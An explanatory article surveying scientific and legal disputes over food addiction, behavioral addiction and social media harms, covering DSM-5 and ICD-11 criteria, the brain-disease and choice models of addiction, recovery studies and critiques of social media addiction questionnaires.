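# Scientific disputes over food addiction, behavioral addiction and screen-time harms

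## What is claimed about food, screens and addiction

Researchers in psychiatry, nutrition science and media research disagree about food addiction, behavioral addiction and the harms of screen time. A behavioral addiction is an addiction to an activity, such as gambling, rather than a drug. It is widely believed that food companies, social media platforms and pornography sites sell products that hijack evolved drives, addict their users and harm them. Some clinicians, researchers and public officials defend nearly all of this view. Skeptics usually accept some of it but differ on which parts they reject.

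Take a woman who opens a package of cookies after dinner, meaning to eat two, and finishes the package. The next evening she opens Instagram at nine and puts the phone down at midnight. She regrets both. Someone who holds the popular view would make four separate claims about her evenings:

- The product is addictive, so she has lost some of her control over using it.
- The product harms her, in her weight, sleep, mood or something else that a researcher could measure.
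- The product works by exploiting an evolved drive, such as a taste for sugar and fat or a concern with what other people think of her. (Biologists call an artificial trigger that outdoes the natural one a supernormal stimulus.)
- The company designed the product to do this.

Officials and lawyers tend to make several of these claims at once. San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu has sued ten large manufacturers, including Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola and Nestle USA, over ultra-processed food, meaning industrial food made mostly from refined ingredients and additives (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). He alleges that the companies knew their products made people sick and kept designing more addictive ones. As evidence of harm, he cites studies that link such food to type 2 diabetes, heart disease and depression. He adds that obesity and diabetes rose over the decades in which the food spread,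 though the rise could have other causes. As evidence about design, he cites the purchase of big food brands by Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds from the 1960s on, and the staff and technology the tobacco companies shared with them. He also cites a meeting in Minneapolis in April 1999, where Kraft vice president Michael Mudd warned the heads of other food companies that the toll on public health rivaled that of tobacco. The warning is good evidence of what the executives had heard, but much weaker evidence of how much disease the food had caused.

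The Consumer Brands Association, the manufacturers' trade group, responds that "ultra-processed" has no agreed scientific definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *San Francisco sues companies over ‘ultra-processed’ foods*. This objection has some force against claims about the whole category, but less against claims about soda, which is ultra-processed under any definition.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury accepted similar claims about screens and awarded $6 million to Kaley, a 20-year-old who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11 (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many "likes" her posts had. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and beauty filters, and showed the jury internal Meta documents about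 attracting children before their teens. Meta and Google mainly disputed the harm. They argued that there is no scientific proof linking social media to mental illness, that Kaley's medical records described abuse at home, and that her own therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. His argument assumes that continued use is a sign of satisfaction, which people who call the product addictive deny.

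The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and the companies have appealed (Newsradio 600 KOGO, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The jurors had to decide whether compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in one plaintiff's troubles, not what Instagram does to the average teenager.

### How the claims come apart

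Products can harm people without addicting them. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. That harm doesn't depend on whether children find Instagram hard to put down. Chiu says that heavy processing changes how people digest food. If so, it could harm even someone who dislikes the food and eats it because it is cheap.

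A product can also be addictive for a few people and harmless to most. The American Psychiatric Association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (2026) estimates that 2–3% of people worldwide have a gaming disorder, and describes moderate gaming as harmless and possibly good for social life. Anyone with the disorder suffers, because impairment is part of its definition.

A baker who makes a plum tart exploits an evolved taste for sugar, and nobody thinks worse of the baker for it. Tobacco is addictive even though no one inherits an appetite for smoke. The lawsuits don't depend on the claim about evolved drives either. Chiu is suing for deceptive marketing and public nuisance, and Kaley sued over defective design. Michigan Public describes the apps in the verdict as engineered to exploit children's developing brains, but that description concerns the users' age rather than drives they inherited.

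Finally, the claim that a product was designed to be addictive is about its maker's intentions. Opium was addictive long before any company sold it, and a company can try to make a habit-forming app and fail. According to one document in the Los Angeles trial, Meta had to bring children in as "tweens" to win with teens, which shows what managers wanted. According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps. That comes closer to showing that the managers succeeded, although the children might have returned more often simply because they liked Instagram better.

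### The DSM-5 criteria for addiction

In everyday speech, "addiction" has a broad meaning. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* notes that journalists and others sometimes overuse the word, applying it to sugar, screens and exercise. Clinicians use it more narrowly, based on two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the DSM, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5, with a text revision called DSM-5-TR), and the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the ICD, now in its eleventh (ICD-11).

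The DSM-5 name for addiction to a drug is substance use disorder. UCSF's *What is Substance Use Disorder* sets out its 11 symptoms in four groups:

- Impaired control: (1) using more of the substance, or for longer, than intended; (2) wanting to cut down or stop and failing; (3) spending a lot of time using it or recovering from it; (4) craving it.
- Social impairment: (5) neglecting duties at work, school or home; (6) carrying on although use causes trouble with family or friends; (7) giving up activities that once mattered.
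- Risky use: (8) using it in dangerous situations, such as driving; (9) carrying on although it causes or worsens a physical or mental health problem.
- Tolerance and withdrawal: (10) needing more for the same effect; (11) feeling ill when the effects wear off.

Two or three symptoms make the disorder mild, four or five moderate, and six or more severe. The symptoms must occur within the same 12 months, and the pattern of use must cause clinically significant impairment or distress.

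The woman with the cookies ate more than she intended, which resembles the first symptom. If she has also tried several times to stop buying them and failed, she has two. If cookies were a drug, that would be enough for a mild disorder, provided that the eating distressed her badly enough or interfered with her life. That condition matters because plenty of people overeat and wish they did not. Some symptoms also apply to new products better than others. A driver who reads messages at the wheel fits the symptom about dangerous situations well, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a cookie.

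Under DSM-5, any two symptoms are enough for a diagnosis of substance use disorder. According to *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, that allows 2,036 different combinations, and two people can each have a moderate disorder, with five symptoms apiece, without sharing any. The diagnosis does not require withdrawal. *Food Addiction in the Light of DSM-5* notes that the manual describes no withdrawal syndrome for hallucinogens or inhalants, yet people can have a use disorder with either. DSM-5 does include caffeine withdrawal, but it lists caffeine use disorder only as a condition that needs more research. The manual therefore does not support the argument that sugar cannot be addictive because nobody goes into withdrawal from it, or that coffee must be addictive because people do.

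The current list of symptoms dates from 2013. The previous edition, DSM-IV, had two diagnoses: abuse, which required one of four criteria, and dependence, which required three of seven. *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders* explains that the split treated dependence as one dimension of a person's problems and the social consequences of heavy use as another. Later research favored a single scale, and the revisers merged the two diagnoses, dropped a criterion about legal problems and added craving. *Genetics of substance use disorders* cites a comparison by Compton and colleagues, who found that for alcohol, cocaine and opioids, a threshold of four or more of the new symptoms best matched the old diagnosis of dependence. Much of what now counts as a mild disorder would probably not have counted as dependence before 2013. The reported number of people "addicted" to something can therefore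 depend heavily on whether researchers require two symptoms or four.

Whether someone meets the criteria can also depend on who applies them. The American Psychiatric Association's *DSM-5-TR Update* (2024) warns against using the criteria in a "rigid cookbook fashion" and describes them as guidelines for trained clinicians. Surveys have to apply them more mechanically. *DSM-5 Criteria for Alcohol and Cannabis Use Disorders* drew on a survey in which people who had used the drug on six or more days in the past year answered yes or no to each of the 11 symptoms, and the researchers counted the yes answers. The Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that applies the DSM criteria to eating, also relies on people's own reports.

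### Which addictions the manuals recognize

*Current Advances in Behavioral Addictions* (2024) explains that gambling is the only behavioral addiction DSM-5 includes as a full diagnosis, and that ICD-11 adds gaming. ICD-11 also includes compulsive sexual behavior disorder, but Billieux, Fineberg and colleagues (2024), in *Disorders Due to Addictive Behaviors and Impulse Control Disorders*, describe it as an impulse control disorder, like kleptomania and pyromania.

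| Condition | DSM-5-TR | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling disorder | Yes, as an addictive disorder | Yes, as an addictive disorder |
| Gaming disorder | Only as a condition for further study | Yes, as an addictive disorder |
| Compulsive sexual behavior disorder | No | Yes, as an impulse control disorder |
| Food addiction | No | No |
| Pornography addiction | No | No |
| Social media addiction | No | No |

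This was still the position in May 2026, when the American Psychiatric Association's page on gaming still listed the condition for further research. The only proposal open for public comment that spring concerned autism, according to the association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-5-TR)* page.

The last three entries for ICD-11 need a qualification, because the manual has a code for "other specified" addictive disorders that a clinician can use for a pattern with no entry of its own. *Addressing gender disparities in the efficacy of psychological interventions for behavioral addictions* names pornography use, social network use and food addiction only as candidates for this code, and researchers have not settled on criteria for many of them. The Yale psychiatrist Marc Potenza likewise says in Psychiatric News that doctors have no defined criteria for calling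 a patient's social media use an addiction.

Public warnings often use a broader term, "problematic internet use". In November 2026 a group of researchers called it highly prevalent, increasing and harmful, and included pornography, online shopping and compulsive searching about one's health in it, according to The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026). The experts in Euronews' *‘Problematic internet use’ is a growing health concern, experts warn* (2026) said that features designed to keep people online can fuel harmful use, and asked for stricter regulation of platforms. Neither manual has a diagnosis by that name. Ulisse, Albitar and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions*, treat the term as another name for internet use disorder, which they say neither manual formally recognizes.

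### What a diagnosis establishes

Gambling's history shows how much the table reflects the judgment of committees. DSM-III classed pathological gambling as an impulse-control disorder in 1980. DSM-5 moved it to the addictions in 2013, citing brain imaging and neurochemical tests, according to Live Science's *Should compulsive shopping and gaming be considered an addiction?*. There was evidence for the move, but the disorder itself had not changed.

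When the WHO announced its new diagnosis of compulsive sexual behavior, it said that scientists were still debating whether the condition is a behavioral addiction, the South China Morning Post reported in *‘Compulsive sexual behaviour’ is a real mental disorder, says WHO*. According to the clinicians' site gcp.network, the WHO included the diagnosis partly because member states had said they needed to develop services for these patients.

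A condition can also be missing from a manual for practical reasons. The American Psychiatric Association put gaming in the back of DSM-5 hoping to prompt research, and limited the criteria to games, excluding social media and general internet use. Prolonged grief disorder became a DSM diagnosis only with the text revision, though people had grieved that way before. Mark Griffiths, who studies behavioral addictions at Nottingham Trent University, told Live Science that gaming will "definitely" be a full disorder in the next DSM. Griffiths thinks people do become addicted to social media, shopping and sex, but would leave those out for now because most of the research is poor and a diagnosis makes little sense without an effective treatment. The lack of a treatment is a reason not to list a condition, but it is no reason to doubt that the condition exists. Nathan Carroll, a psychiatrist, told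 the same reporter that there is strong evidence for shopping addiction and some good evidence for addiction to social media and pornography.

Inclusion in the diagnostic manuals gives a disorder a shared set of criteria and some official standing. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* lists clinical recognition, insurance reimbursement and research priorities among the things that depend on where a disorder appears. Inclusion does not settle the separate question of whether addiction is a brain disease. Nor does it show that the product is to blame or that the company intended the result. Alcohol use disorder, for example, is in both manuals, but that is not evidence of what brewers intended or how the ordinary drinker is doing.

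To find out how ordinary users are doing, researchers mostly compare averages. An effect size is how large a difference or an association is, as opposed to whether a study can detect it. Researchers often state it as a fraction of a standard deviation (SD) so that they can compare results from different scales. The SD is the usual measure of spread, and is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. On a measure that follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average.

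Suppose heavy users of an app score 3 points lower than light users on a well-being scale with a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The effect size is 3 divided by 15, or 0.2 SD. If both groups follow a bell curve with that spread, about 42% of the heavy users still score above the average light user. A study with tens of thousands of participants could reliably detect even a gap of 0.3 points, or 0.02 SD, which hardly any user would notice.

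## Is addiction a brain disease or a pattern of choice?

The DSM criteria describe how an addicted person behaves but don't explain why. Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy (2015) write in *Alternative Models of Addiction* that for much of the twentieth century, people saw addiction either as a moral failure or as a brain disease that left the addicted person no choice. The disease view became scientific orthodoxy as tools for studying the brain improved. Its main rival today is the view that addicted people choose to use drugs, for reasons that make sense at the time. Most of the evidence concerns drugs, but the dispute also matters for food and apps, because the popular claim is that they can override a person's will.

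### The brain-disease model

Nora Volkow, a longtime director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, is the best-known defender of the disease view. In *Neurobiologic Advances from the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, Volkow, Koob and McLellan (2016) reserve the word "addiction" for severe substance use disorder, in which a person takes a drug compulsively despite wanting to stop. They describe a three-stage cycle and attribute each stage to changes in particular parts of the brain.

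The cycle begins with binge and intoxication. The drug causes a sharp release of the signaling chemical dopamine in the brain's reward regions. With repetition, the dopamine response shifts to cues that come before the drug, such as a certain bar, friend or mood. These cues then trigger cravings, even long after the person has quit. Food and sex stop driving dopamine cells once a person has had enough, but drugs keep raising dopamine directly. Volkow and colleagues think this helps explain why compulsive use is more common with drugs than with food or sex.

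The next stage is withdrawal and negative affect. Researchers found that an addicted person's brain releases much less dopamine in response to the drug, although they had expected it to release more. The drug brings less euphoria than it once did, and ordinary pleasures such as seeing friends also lose some of their appeal. The extended amygdala, a region involved in stress, becomes overactive, and the person feels wretched whenever the drug wears off. People at this stage take the drug mainly for relief, and each binge makes the next low worse.

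In the last stage, preoccupation and anticipation (craving), dopamine and glutamate signaling is impaired in the prefrontal cortex, which people use to make decisions and restrain impulses. As a result, someone can sincerely resolve to quit and then fail. The claim about lost control depends mostly on this stage. The changes in the other two would explain why a person badly wants the drug but not a loss of control, since many people go without things they badly want.

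Volkow and colleagues estimate that about 10% of people exposed to addictive drugs develop severe addiction, and say that genes, early use, stressful surroundings and mental illness all raise the risk. They also credit the brain disease model with practical benefits, including a 2008 US law that made insurers cover addiction on the same terms as other illnesses. These benefits are a good reason to like the model, but they aren't evidence that it is true.

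### The choice model

Gene Heyman, a psychologist at Boston College, accepts that drugs change the brain. In *Addiction and Choice*, Heyman (2013) argues that these changes don't show that drug use is compulsive, because all behavior, including voluntary behavior, has a biological basis. On this account, people become addicted through the same rules of choice that lead others to procrastinate or skip exercise. They pick whichever option is better at the moment, and together those choices leave them worse off than abstaining would.

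Suppose a man decides each evening whether to drink, and drinking makes later evenings worse through bad sleep, lost money and quarrels at home. A sober evening is worth 10 points to him, minus 1 point for each of the previous ten evenings on which he drank. Drinking always adds 2 points to the evening on which he does it.

| Drinking evenings in the past ten | Value of drinking tonight | Value of staying sober tonight |
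|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |

Drinking is the better option in every row. But each evening he drinks lowers his score by a point on each of the next ten evenings, so he gains 2 points and loses 10. He gets 10 points an evening if he never drinks and 2 if he always drinks.

Quitting is unpleasant at first. After ten straight evenings of drinking, his first sober evening is worth 0 points and his second is worth 1. Drinking would have given him 2 points each evening. After five sober evenings, his total equals what he would have had by drinking, and after ten he has 45 points instead of 20.

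Heyman calls the best choice for tonight a local optimum and the best choice over the long run a global optimum. A man who compares only tonight's options will keep drinking, although nothing prevents him from stopping. He may stop if something draws his attention to the longer run, such as a child who has begun to notice his drinking. Heyman isn't blaming him. *Pleasure and Addiction* describes choice theorists as trying to escape a standoff between medical models that deny addicted people's agency and moral models that condemn them.

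Some laboratory evidence supports the account. In a choice task that Heyman ran with a colleague, current and former heavy drug users were more likely than other people to take the option that was better at that moment, even though it reduced their total. But the disease model predicts the same result, since people with an impaired prefrontal cortex should also be bad at planning ahead.

Heyman's criticism of the brain evidence is stronger. Most imaging studies compare addicted people with others at a single point in time, so they can't show that brain differences cause the drug use. Some of the differences may predate it. Volkow and colleagues themselves report that children with certain changes in the frontal cortex are at greater risk of later addiction.

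Experiments on rats can separate cause from effect more easily than studies of people can. Heyman cites one in which rats that had taken a great deal of cocaine still preferred saccharin when they could have either. In another, rats had about an 85% chance of switching from cocaine to saccharin, however much cocaine they had taken before. If the brain changes compelled drug use, heavier exposure should have made switching rarer. But a rat choosing a sweet drink is in a very different situation from a person trying to give up heroin.

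### Soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam

The most famous evidence about people comes from Lee Robins, a sociologist who studied American soldiers returning from Vietnam. The Nixon administration feared that many of them were addicted, and commissioned Robins to find out what happened to them. According to Hall and Weier (2016), in *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, Robins drew a random sample of 450 enlisted men who came home in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive for opiates that month. Interviewers reached 95% of them 8 to 12 months later and obtained urine samples from 92%.

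In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. After they came home, 10% used heroin at least once, but just under 1% of all the men became addicted again, which is about 5% of those who had been addicted in Vietnam. At the time, clinicians considered heroin addiction nearly incurable, because more than 90% of treated addicts in the United States relapsed within a year.

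Most of the veterans said heroin was easy to get where they lived. They gave ordinary reasons for not using it: fear of addiction, illness or arrest, and the disapproval of friends and family.

Hall and Weier warn against reading too much into this. Heroin in Vietnam was about 90% pure and cost around $6 a day, so most users smoked it and only 9% injected. Most used it less than daily and for under a year. In the United States, a $20 bag was about 10% pure, and injecting was the efficient way to use it. The veterans' habits had therefore been milder than those of addicts at home, and heroin was much less attractive once they returned. Some also seem to have replaced heroin with alcohol. Three years after their return, more than a third of the veterans had serious alcohol problems, which were worst among those who had used heroin.

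Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that opiate dependence usually leaves people unable to stop. Heyman (2013), in *Quitting Drugs*, reports that only 6% of the men who were dependent when they left Vietnam went into treatment, and nearly 70% of those relapsed within a year, compared with fewer than 12% of the other men. This is probably because the men with the worst problems sought help, not because treatment caused relapses. Clinicians probably rarely saw the others, which helps explain why they were so pessimistic.

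### How many people recover

Surveys of the general population avoid this bias because they include people who never see a clinician. The most useful is the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC), which interviewed 43,093 American adults in 2001 and 2002. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used its data in *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* to estimate how many people who become dependent on a drug eventually stop meeting the criteria, and how soon.

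| Drug | People ever dependent in the sample | Years until half had remitted | Estimated share who remit in their lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 6,937 | 26 | 83.7% |
| Alcohol | 4,781 | 14 | 90.6% |
| Cannabis | 530 | 6 | 97.2% |
| Cocaine | 408 | 5 | 99.2% |

Most of them probably recovered without formal treatment, which researchers call natural recovery. Heyman notes that in the same survey, no more than 16% of people currently dependent on a drug were in treatment, even counting self-help groups and religious counseling.

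Cocaine users recovered about five times as fast as smokers, although cocaine is not usually considered the milder drug. The drugs differ chemically, but also in how soon continued use causes serious problems. A cocaine user soon risks arrest and the loss of money and a job, whereas a smoker can continue for decades before suffering the worst harm. If that explains part of the gap, dependence on legal and cheap products may last longer than dependence on illegal ones.

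Heyman also found that the share of still-dependent people who went into remission each year was roughly constant, however long they had been dependent. If drugs gradually destroyed the ability to quit, that share should fall. Heyman concludes that people who quit early and those who quit late have the same disorder and differ only in how long it lasts.

A common objection is that surveys miss the worst cases, including people in prison or on the street. Heyman replies by calculating how many people the surveys would have to have missed. In the later surveys, about 80 of every 100 people who had ever been dependent on an illegal drug were in remission. If the surveys missed another 25 people for every 100 they found, and none of those 25 had quit, the rate would be 80 out of 125, or 64%. For the rate to fall to 20%, the surveys would have to have missed 300 people for every 100 they found,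 all still addicted. About one in ten American adults would then have been addicted to an illegal drug at some point, which is not believable, so the missing cases can't make the true remission rate low.

Deaths are harder to account for, because someone who dies of an overdose at 25 can't be interviewed at 40 and counted as having failed to quit. This matters a great deal for heroin, which the table leaves out. The interviews also took place before fentanyl spread through the American drug supply.

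Studies that follow the same people over time give less encouraging results. Calabria and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic review of prospective studies investigating remission*, pooled such studies for several illegal drugs. When they counted people lost to follow-up as not having remitted, the estimated remission rates for amphetamines, opioids and cocaine each fell by about 60%. The true rates must lie between these conservative estimates and the higher ones, but the gap shows how much the results depend on what happened to the people researchers lost track of.

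Researchers in the Australian Treatment Outcome Study followed people with heroin dependence for 18 to 20 years. The share who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% to 24.4%, with no further fall after year 11. This plateau doesn't fit Heyman's constant rate of quitting very well, and suggests that a minority of heavy users have something like the chronic condition Volkow describes.

People in remission can also be far from healthy. In *Introduction to the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions*, a quarter of people who had once been dependent on alcohol were still dependent, 27.3% were in partial remission, and 11.8% had no symptoms but drank at risky levels. The remaining 36% or so either abstained or drank little. *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* found that 72% of Canadians with past cannabis dependence had remitted, but only 53% were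 free of any mental illness, addiction or suicidal thoughts, compared with 92% of other Canadians. Some of those problems may have begun before the cannabis use.

Gambling figures matter most for the wider debate because gambling involves no drug. *Natural recovery and treatment-seeking in pathological gambling* (Slutske, 2006) analyzed two national US surveys. Of the people who had ever had the disorder, 36–39% reported no gambling problems in the past year, though only 7–12% had ever sought treatment or attended Gamblers Anonymous. About a third had recovered without either. The recovery rate is lower than the roughly 80% for illegal drugs, but Slutske required people to have no problems at all, while the drug surveys allowed up to two symptoms. Both sets of surveys also relied on people's memories in one interview, and a year without problems may not mean lasting recovery.

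### What recovery proves

Even if every figure above were exactly right, addiction could still be a disease. People recover from pneumonia, often without treatment, and nobody thinks they chose to have it. High remission rates count against the claim that addiction is usually chronic, but they provide little evidence about whether a person had control before recovering.

Volkow and colleagues also reserve the term "addiction" for severe disorders, whereas NESARC counted everyone who met the less demanding DSM-IV standard for dependence. Many of the people who recovered may therefore never have been addicted in Volkow's sense. Heyman worries, with some justification, that this defense can make the disease model impossible to refute, if its supporters decide that anyone who recovers was never really addicted. Supporters can avoid this problem by identifying severe cases in advance and then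 seeing how many recover.

Heyman's better argument is about why people quit. Former addicts often say that they wanted to be better parents or to stop embarrassing their families. Those who are married, better educated and better paid are more likely to quit. Heyman takes these as signs that quitting is a decision, and says that recovery from diabetes or heart disease doesn't depend on such things. He overstates the contrast, since people with money and family support tend to do better with those diseases as well. People also don't always know why they changed. A more direct test is to change the incentives and see whether behavior changes.

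### Paying people to abstain

In contingency management, patients give regular urine or breath samples and receive money, vouchers or prizes when the samples show no drug. *Neurocognitive outcomes in adolescents with and without four weeks of cannabis abstinence* reports a trial with adolescents who used cannabis. Researchers offered 125 of them payments that rose over four weeks as long as tests confirmed that they had stopped, and monitored another 94 for the same period with no reward for stopping.

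In the drinking example, a reward worth 3 points for each sober evening would make staying sober worth one point more than drinking, even for a man who thinks only about tonight.

Stephen Higgins, an early researcher in the field, found that cocaine users who received incentives and education about the drug stayed abstinent significantly longer than those in 12-step treatment, according to *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*. The United States has no approved medication for addiction to stimulants such as cocaine and methamphetamine, and *The path forward for substance use disorder treatment using contingency management* rates payment as the best-supported treatment. Several states, including California and Washington, have begun testing payment through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

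The evidence on whether the benefit lasts is mixed. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites a meta-analysis in which patients who had received payments were more likely to be abstinent a year later than patients in other treatments. It also cites a recent study that found lower mortality among patients with stimulant use disorder who had received payments. But in a trial with 70 homeless smokers, described in *Feasibility and acceptability of strategies aiming to increase smoking cessation rates*, the advantage had disappeared six months after the program. The choice model would predict this if payment changes the value of a person's immediate options and nothing else in their life improves.

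Payment can reduce drug use but cannot stop the tremor of Parkinson's disease, so addiction is not compulsive in the way a tremor is. A defender of the disease model can still hold that addiction weakens control without removing it, and that a reward compensates for the weakness. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* similarly proposes that a concrete alternative reward prompts people to deliberate when they would otherwise act without much thought. On this reading, patients can control their drug use when treatment supplies the right conditions, and may struggle without them.

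### Positions between disease and choice

Several researchers reject both the claim that addicted people cannot stop and the claim that they are choosing in the ordinary way. In *The Biology of Desire* (2015), the neuroscientist Marc Lewis accepts that addiction changes the brain, but argues that any deep habit does too. In his view, people learn an addiction by repeatedly pursuing a very attractive goal, and can outgrow it through further learning. *Conflicting theories on addiction aetiology* objects that this view is closer to the disease model than it seems, because learning theorists also describe people losing control over their habits. The choice between calling the result a disease and calling it a bad habit may then be mostly a matter of wording.

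The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that addicted people can generally still choose, but often only between poor options. Someone in chronic pain or deep poverty may take heroin because it is the only relief available. On this view, helping them means improving their alternatives as well as treating the craving.

Experiments support the importance of alternatives. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* reviewed studies in which drug users chose between a drug and another reward. People with more severe dependence reliably chose the drug more often. They were not consistently more responsive to drug cues or less responsive to punishment, although theories of habit and compulsion predict both. A laboratory choice with small stakes may not capture what happens during severe withdrawal, but the finding about cues fits poorly with the disease model,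 which gives cues a central role.

Nick Heather, a clinical psychologist, calls addiction a disorder of choice whose defining feature is that people repeatedly break their own resolutions to stop or cut down. His account describes many addicted people better than the simplest reading of Heyman's model does. A man who pours a drink while telling himself that he shouldn't has already considered the long-term consequences, and drinks anyway. Heyman can reply that the man's preferences change as the evening approaches, as happens when people steeply discount delayed rewards. On both accounts, he acts voluntarily at each moment and needs more than good intentions to stop.

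### Can a product override a person's will?

On the disease model, people first use a drug voluntarily, and the drug can come close to taking away their choice only after repeated use and in a minority of users. It would take further evidence to show that a snack or an app changes the stress system and the prefrontal cortex in the same way as a drug. Volkow and colleagues also apply the model to behavioral addictions, but acknowledge that this is still controversial, especially for obesity.

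On the choice model, products don't override anyone's will, but they can still leave users worse off. The woman who opened Instagram at nine and put her phone down at midnight may have found each new post slightly more appealing than getting up, though she would have preferred to spend the evening differently. In the Los Angeles trial, Mark Zuckerberg asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. On this model, they keep using it because the next few minutes are attractive, so their continued use is weak evidence that the whole evening was worth it.

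If Pickard is right, some people will find the same product much harder to stop using than others will. A lonely teenager with nowhere to go gives up less by staying on the phone than one with friends waiting outside. A company could truthfully say that most of its users can stop whenever they like, and still profit from those who find it hardest. Heather's account suggests asking users whether they have tried and failed to cut back, because long hours of use could reflect either a broken resolution or a hobby.

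Sellers matter under all of these models. About a fifth of the soldiers in Vietnam became dependent on opiates when heroin was cheap, pure and easy to smoke, and most of them stopped after returning home, where it was none of those things. Companies can increase overuse, even among people who remain able to stop, by making their products cheaper and easier to get and use.

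## When does a behavior count as an addiction? Gambling, gaming and social media

Gambling was the first addiction in the DSM that involved no drug, and *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders* describes its inclusion as a likely paradigm shift. If people can become addicted without taking a drug, addiction may depend on changes in the brain's own signaling chemicals, and drugs are only one way to cause them.

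The brain research behind the move suggested that gambling activates reward systems much as drugs do. People with gambling problems also have some of the same symptoms as drug users. They need bigger bets to feel the same excitement, become restless when they try to stop, and repeatedly fail to cut down. Gambling also causes harm that other people can check, such as debts and unpaid rent.

DSM-5 did not add shopping, exercise or sex, citing too little evidence to settle on criteria or to describe how such problems usually develop. The case for gaming has since become somewhat stronger, as it now has its own entry in ICD-11 and patients seek treatment for it. *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Rumpf, Achab and colleagues, 2018) also cites studies linking excessive gaming to less gray matter and to a dopamine deficiency. Heyman's objection to brain scans of drug users applies here too,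 since the differences may have existed before the gaming.

The case for social media addiction depends mostly on questionnaires. Users spend time rather than money, and it is hard to say how much time is too much. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* cites researchers who warn that heavy use alone is not an addiction.

### The components model

Many of the questionnaires draw on a model that Mark Griffiths, the Nottingham Trent psychologist, set out in 2005. Griffiths holds that any addiction, with or without a drug, has six components:

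- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behavior.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to get a thrill or to escape bad feelings.
- Tolerance: the person needs more of it for the same effect.
- Withdrawal: the person feels bad when unable to do it.
- Conflict: it causes trouble with other people, with work or within the person.
- Relapse: the person returns to the old pattern after cutting down.

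Griffiths argues that addictions must have something in common, or there is no point in using one word for them. That is reasonable, but some of the components mean less when no drug is involved. A drinker develops tolerance because the body adapts to alcohol, whereas a gamer may play for longer just because the next level is harder. *The Harmful Dysfunction Analysis applied to the concept of behavioral addiction* (Amendola, Hengartner and Wakefield, 2025) cites two studies of computer and game users which suggest that tolerance, euphoria and thinking about the activity a lot are peripheral to addiction.

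In the best-known objection, *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015) argue that researchers have been using a method that can classify almost any daily activity as an addiction. A researcher picks something that people do a lot and describes it in the language of drug use. The researcher then rewrites the drug criteria as a questionnaire and shows that high scorers resemble drug users in other ways, such as being impulsive. None of these steps is likely to show that the activity is merely an absorbing hobby. In 2019, Griffiths listed tests for addiction to dancing, tanning, Tinder and television series.

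Billieux and colleagues want researchers to study the psychological processes behind a behavior instead of checking it against a list. They also complain that researchers propose new addictions without carefully examining the harm these behaviors cause. *Transdiagnostic or Disorder Specific?* takes up this second complaint and recommends asking people who have had the problem what it was like.

A defender of the components model can reply that few dancers would have all six components, because conflict and relapse in particular would exclude most happy enthusiasts. But researchers often don't require all six. "Development of a Facebook Addiction Scale", which introduced the Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale with one question for each component, suggested a lenient rule that requires a score of at least 3 out of 5 on any four questions.

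### A questionnaire about addiction to friends

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2021) tested this approach with a satire, *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*. They took 37 items from the Bergen scale and three other Facebook and social media questionnaires and replaced the references to social media with "spending time with friends". Participants rated statements such as "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

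The researchers recruited through 11 British universities, and 807 people completed the survey. Most were women, and the average age was 28. The questionnaire passed the usual tests of quality, and scores were fairly stable when 313 participants answered again four weeks later. People with higher scores spent more time with friends and reported more risky behavior, such as taking risks with their health.

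Under the lenient rule, anyone who scored 3 or more on at least 19 of the 37 items counted as addicted to their friends. This included 558 people, or 69% of the sample. Under a stricter rule that required a score of 3 or more on every item, only five people (0.62%) qualified.

The individual answers help explain the 69%. People tended to agree that they often thought about time spent with friends (average 3.9), but not that friends had damaged their work or studies (2.0). Twenty of the items were in a group Satchell and colleagues labeled "social rumination", mostly about thinking about friends and wanting to see them. Someone could therefore reach 19 without reporting any harm.

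The satire is somewhat unfair to its targets. A 3 on the Bergen scale means "sometimes", but a 3 on the satirical scale means "neither agree nor disagree", so a participant who gave the neutral answer to every item would count as an addict. Eleven of the items also came from a scale designed for ordinary Facebook users, not for detecting addiction.

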